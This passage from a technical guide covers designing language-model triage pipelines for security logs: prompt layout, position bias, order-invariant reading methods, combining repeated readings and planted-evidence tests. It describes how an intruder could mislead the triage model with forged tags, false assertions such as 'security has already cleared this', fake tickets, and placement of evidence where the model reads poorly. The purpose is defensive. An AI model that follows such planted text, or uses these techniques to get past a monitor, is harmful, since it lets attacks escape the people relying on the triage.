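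Since the operator doesn't know where the evidence will be, a reasonable default is to put the full rules first, then the case, then a short reminder of the question and the permitted verdicts. The rules stay reusable, and the reminder adds only a few dozen tokens. This layout seems less risky than moving the question to the end. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on judgments about images, with misleading hints in some prompts. The hints lowered accuracy by 5 points when the question came first, 15 when it came last and 7 when it appeared in both places.

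Worked examples belong with the rules at the start. Cobbina and Zhou found that putting the examples after the question changed more than 30 percent of answers in question-answering tasks without improving accuracy.

### Marking off untrusted text

Anthropic recommends wrapping each document in labeled tags that separate it from the instructions and name its source. An intruder could forge a closing tag in an e-mail and follow it with false instructions. The pipeline can prevent this by removing such tags from the records, or by using a new random label in every request. It should also take each document's source name from its own logs, never from a signature inside the text.

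Tags don't stop false text from changing a model's answers, however. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) inserted a note naming a wrong answer into 300 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B almost always answered correctly without it. Some notes only asserted the answer, and others added a persuasive false argument. A bare assertion caused more errors after the answer options (21.7 percent) than at the end of the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions (10.9 percent). A note with a false argument caused more errors before the question (67.2 percent) than after the options (40.4 percent).

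Moving the note from the system message to the start of the user's message, without changing its place relative to the question, changed the error rate by only a few points. Keeping untrusted text out of the system message therefore gives a pipeline little protection on its own. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organizer instead of another participant raised the error rate by at least 10 points, as did writing it in a confident tone.

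In triage, an opponent could insert a bare assertion, such as "security has already cleared this", or an argument, such as a false help-desk ticket about a database migration. Ni found that arguments did the most harm when they came before the question and assertions when they came after it, so the case is exposed to one or the other whether the question goes last or first. Ni tested only one model, with its built-in reasoning switched off, on questions it could answer from memory, but the results give no reason to think any single position is safe for text written by an opponent.

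### Choosing the order of the evidence

Whoever writes an input should not be able to decide where its parts fall in the prompt. In the earlier example, a model detects 95 percent of attacks when the evidence is in the first or last third of a file, but only 80 percent when it is in the middle. If the software places the evidence in a random third, an intruder cannot keep it in the middle, and the miss rate stays at 10 percent instead of rising to 20.

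| Order | Main advantage | What is lost | How an author can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest or newest first | Shows the sequence of events | Evidence may stay in a weak position | By timing actions and adding routine records |
| By relevance | Puts likely evidence in a strong position | Links between neighboring records | By writing text that ranks high or low |
| Random | No author can predict positions | The visible sequence of events | Only by adding records, which dilutes the evidence |
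| Rotated blocks | Mostly keeps the sequence and varies positions | Continuity where the blocks join | Only by adding records |

The order of events can be evidence. A ticket about a migration is more convincing if somebody filed it before the database was copied than if they filed it an hour afterwards. After a shuffle, the model can still work out the sequence from timestamps, but it may make mistakes when it has to do this across thousands of records.

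Rotation avoids most of this loss. The software divides the file into three equal blocks, A, B and C, each in time order and labeled with its dates. The model reads the file three times, in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so every passage appears once in the first third, once in the middle third and once in the last. Reading the file forwards and backwards would leave passages in the middle there both times. Neighboring blocks should overlap by a few records, as chunks do.

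If the budget allows only one reading, the software can choose one of the three rotations at random. It should choose after the file is complete and store the choice so that someone can reproduce the verdict. A fixed rule also works if the author can't predict the resulting order. For example, the software could sort records by a code computed from each record and a secret key. Alphabetical order would be a poor choice because anyone could start a message with "AAA".

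Ordering the input by relevance can help when it is known which positions a model favors. In *Lost at the End* (2026), three small models that read both images and text answered 16 to 26 percent more of all questions correctly when the key passage came first among ten than when it came last. *Attention Basin* (2025) proposes measuring each model's attention to different positions once, then placing the most relevant documents where attention is strongest. But the best position can depend on the task as well as the model. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that when answering questions from 20 documents, most models did better with the key document near the beginning or end than in the middle. In multiple-choice tasks, the first position was generally much better than all others.

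Ordering by relevance also requires untrusted text to be scored before the triage model reads it. If the theft is misclassified as a routine backup, those lines will be placed where the triage model is more likely to overlook them. It is safer to use relevance order for an additional reading, while the main readings cover the whole file in an order that doesn't depend on its content.

Separate prompts remain better for ambiguous cases, because other cases in the same prompt can influence the verdict. If cost forces an operator to combine cases, the software should assign them to batches at random so that nobody can place their own reports around a particular one.

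### Order-invariant reading

An operator who runs an open model can change how the model processes its input instead of changing the input itself. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents one such method, PINE, which needs no training and makes the output independent of the order of the documents. In triage, these documents could be alerts or groups of records.

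PINE changes the two parts of a transformer that make order matter, the causal mask and the position encoding:

1. Attention runs in both directions between documents. Within each document, tokens still draw only on earlier tokens, so word order keeps its meaning.
2. When a document's tokens gather information, PINE numbers the positions as if that document came last.
3. PINE computes how strongly the document attends to each of the others without any position encoding, and averages these values so that long documents gain no advantage.
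4. It then assigns the other documents positions according to those values, with the most relevant one nearest.

PINE repeats this in every layer, and does the same for the tokens after the documents, including those of the answer. None of these steps uses the documents' original order, so if the vectors entering a layer don't depend on that order, neither do the vectors leaving it. By induction, the final output doesn't depend on it either.

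Wang and colleagues tested PINE on pairs of answers to reasoning problems, with one correct answer in each pair. The table shows how often six of their nine models chose the correct answer.

| Model | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
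| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 91.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

The study reports gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases, measured against the shuffled order. But shuffling puts the correct answer first about half the time, so the shuffled score should be close to the average of the first two columns. For the first four models it is lower than both, which the study doesn't explain. Measured against that average instead, PINE's gain falls from 8.7 to about 3.5 points for Llama 3 70B and from 9.9 to less than 1 for Qwen 1.5 32B, while Qwen 1.5 72B with PINE scores nearly 7 points below the average.

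On questions about a set of documents, PINE made Llama 3 70B 1.2 points more accurate than ordinary reading with 10 documents and 2.0 points less accurate with 20. Its main benefit on these questions was avoiding the low accuracy of ordinary reading at the worst positions. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary reading for pairs and eight times as long for 20 documents, although Wang and colleagues had not optimized their program.

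Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found in *RoToR* that PINE isn't fully invariant in practice. Computers store the attention values with limited precision, so many are equal, and the original order can then decide which document goes first. With 30 documents, only 17.3 of the values were distinct on average. RoToR instead uses a single fixed order for all documents and rotates it so that each document in turn comes last. This cut the running time by 43 percent compared with PINE. With RoToR, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 59.0 and 59.5 percent wherever the relevant document stood among the 30, compared with 51.5 to 55.6 percent for ordinary reading. But the reported scores for Qwen 1.5 7B range from 57.0 to 62.8 percent, which shouldn't happen if the method is invariant.

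RoToR's standard version sorts documents alphabetically, which a document's author can exploit, but the method accepts other fixed orders, such as one based on a secret key. Some inputs depend on their order, such as an answer option that reads "none of the above". For these, Yoon and colleagues run both the ordinary and the invariant model and take the more confident answer, with a bonus for the ordinary one. On a large set of exam questions, this averaged 65.7 percent across different orders of the options, almost the same as the ordinary model's 65.5.

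*Set-LLM* (2025) achieves invariance without extra running time, but it requires additional training and its experiments cover only multiple-choice questions. None of the three methods has evidence from long security logs or patient records, and users of closed models can't apply them.

### Combining repeated readings

Suppose one reading has a recall of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If three readings are independent and the system escalates a case when any of them flags it, recall rises to

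1 − 0.3³ = 97.3 percent,

and the false-alarm rate rises to

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3 percent.

A majority vote improves recall much less but almost eliminates false alarms. The last two columns below give the weighted error total per 10,000 cases, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 50.

| Rule | Recall | False alarms | Cost if 3% of cases are real | Cost if 1% are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 70.0% | 5.0% | 4,985 | 1,995 |
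| Any of three flags | 97.3% | 14.3% | 1,788 | 1,547 |
| At least two of three flag | 78.4% | 0.7% | 3,310 | 1,152 |
| All three flag | 34.3% | 0.01% | 9,856 | 3,286 |

Escalating on any flag is not always the best rule, even when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with a majority vote, it catches another 18.9 percent of real cases and wrongly flags another 13.5 percent of harmless ones. If *p* is the share of cases that are real, and *M* and *F* are again the costs of a miss and a false alarm, the any-flag rule is cheaper when

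*p* / (1 − *p*) > 0.716 × *F* / *M*.

If *M* is 50 times *F*, that requires *p* to be above about 1.4 percent. If only 10 alerts in 10,000 are real, a miss would have to be more than 700 times as bad as a false alarm.

Escalating on disagreement means the system closes a case only if all readings dismiss it, and sends split verdicts to a person. It closes the same cases as the any-flag rule, so recall and false alarms don't change, but the analyst can also see how many readings agreed. If 3 percent of cases are real, about 12 percent of those with split verdicts are real, compared with almost 99 percent of those that all three readings flagged. Analysts can therefore start with the cases that every reading flagged and check the split ones more quickly. An operator with too few analysts could send split cases to a stronger model first, but any case that model dismisses could be a real one.

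These figures assume that the readings make independent errors, which is unrealistic when the same model reads the same evidence. Suppose instead that the model never recognizes 20 percent of the real cases, and that each reading catches 87.5 percent of the others. One reading still has a recall of 70 percent, but three readings with the any-flag rule reach only

0.8 × (1 − 0.125³) ≈ 79.8 percent.

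False alarms can overlap in the same way. If the model always flags 4 percent of harmless cases and flags the rest about 1 percent of the time, three readings raise the false alarm rate from 5 to only 7 percent. An operator can check for shared errors by running known harmful cases several times. If the model nearly always gives the same verdict on a case, another reading will add little.

Repeating an identical prompt varies the readings least, and some providers limit other ways to add variation. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models no longer accept the settings that control randomness and don't return token probabilities, and Google advises against changing the randomness setting for Gemini 3. Reordering the records adds variation with any model. In the earlier example, the any-flag rule with three rotations misses at most 5 percent of attacks, even if errors overlap completely, because every attack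 has a reading in a position where the model detects 95 percent. If the errors were independent, the rule would miss 0.05 percent (0.05 × 0.20 × 0.05).

Each reading should be a new request that doesn't contain the earlier verdicts. When Ni gave the model a short note with the right answer, it corrected 80 percent of its wrong first answers, but only 23 percent when the prompt also included its earlier reasoning and answer. Presenting that text as someone else's work didn't solve the problem.

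Extra readings don't have to be expensive. With Soumik's combination of swapping, reasoning and criteria, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human ratings 71.0 percent of the time, slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4, at about a fifteenth of the cost. A majority vote can stop after two matching verdicts, so it rarely needs the third reading. The any-flag rule saves less, because a case can be dismissed only after all three readings. The gains can also be small. Combining four orders by vote added only about 4 points on medical exam questions, and adding a separate challenger and judge did little to reduce AIDA's misses.

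### A test with planted evidence

Whichever layout and rule an operator chooses, they can find out how often the system will miss a real case by planting decisive passages in real files. Published error rates can't show this. The files should be of the same kinds and lengths as those in daily use, and people should have already checked them and found them harmless. The passages should include obvious evidence, evidence that looks routine, and pairs of records that are suspicious only together.

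| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole prompt | How often verdicts flip by chance |
| Depth of the passage | The passage and the file | Position effect |
| Amount of routine text | The passage and its relative depth | Effect of length and dilution |
| Order of the records | All the records | Flip rate |
| An extra copy of the passage at the end | Everything else | Whether a miss depends on position |
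| Whether the passage falls inside the length limit | The passage and the total length | Evidence lost to truncation |

Zhang and colleagues varied position, length and surrounding text independently, which is a useful design to follow. For triage, the surrounding text should include harmless lookalikes, such as a scheduled copy of the same database, and some files should contain only a lookalike so that the test also measures false alarms. The test should cover at least five depths (the start, a quarter, the middle, three quarters and the end), because the weakest position differs between models.

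Moving a passage within a log sorted by date means changing its date too, so the test no longer varies position alone. The tester can instead vary how many routine records come before and after the passage. The test should also run through the entire pipeline and store the exact text that reaches the model, so that the operator can tell whether the model overlooked a passage or never received it.

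The tester should compare results on the same cases, for example with each file's key passage in the middle and then at the end. Only cases that the model catches in one position and misses in the other show which position is worse. McNemar's test, a standard method, uses these cases to check whether misses in one position outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain.

The results should give the miss rate at each depth and length, highlight the worst, and count unfinished answers separately. Ni found that the model failed to finish most often when the misleading advice was strongest, so leaving out unfinished answers would have biased the comparison. The study therefore also calculated results by counting every unfinished answer first against a comparison and then in its favor.

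### How many cases to test

Suppose a pilot suggests that the model misses 20 percent of passages in the middle and 10 percent at the end. It misses 14 percent only in the middle, 4 percent only at the end and 6 percent in both. Let *q* be the share of pairs with different verdicts (0.18) and *D* the difference in miss rates (0.10). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of pairs has to be about

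*n* = (1.96√*q* + 0.84√(*q* − *D*²))² / *D*² ≈ 139.

The tester therefore needs 139 files and 278 readings. Using different files for each position would take about 400 files. Smaller differences require many more files. If the model missed 9 percent of files only in the middle position and 4 percent only in the end position, detecting that 5-point difference would take about 406 pairs. Soumik estimated that 400 pairs were enough to detect differences of 4 to 5 points.

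Real differences can be hard to measure precisely. *RAG-Stress* (2026) compared the effects of word positions in pairs, using 198 questions for one model and 220 for another, and its 95 percent intervals were 11 to 15 points wide. Testing many positions also produces some differences by chance. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter threshold in their main comparison to allow for this, and only 6 of 27 drops passed it. The operator should choose the most important comparison before seeing any results.

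Showing that a miss rate is low also takes many cases. If a model misses none of *n* planted passages, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, so a perfect score on 50 passages is consistent with a true miss rate of about 6 percent. To show that the miss rate at a given depth is below 1 percent, the operator needs about 300 passages without a miss. Planting each of 10 passages in 30 files doesn't count as 300, because all 10 may be easy to detect and the model could still miss an eleventh.

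The operator should keep the test files private and rerun them whenever the model, the prompt or a length limit changes. An upgrade can help a great deal, as it did between MiMo-v2-Flash and MiMo-V2.5-Pro in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. But it can also change where in the input the model performs worst, and the instructions can move too, as they did with GPT-6.2's new interface. Before switching, the operator should run both systems on the same cases and look at the passages that only the new one misses, even if its overall miss rate is lower.
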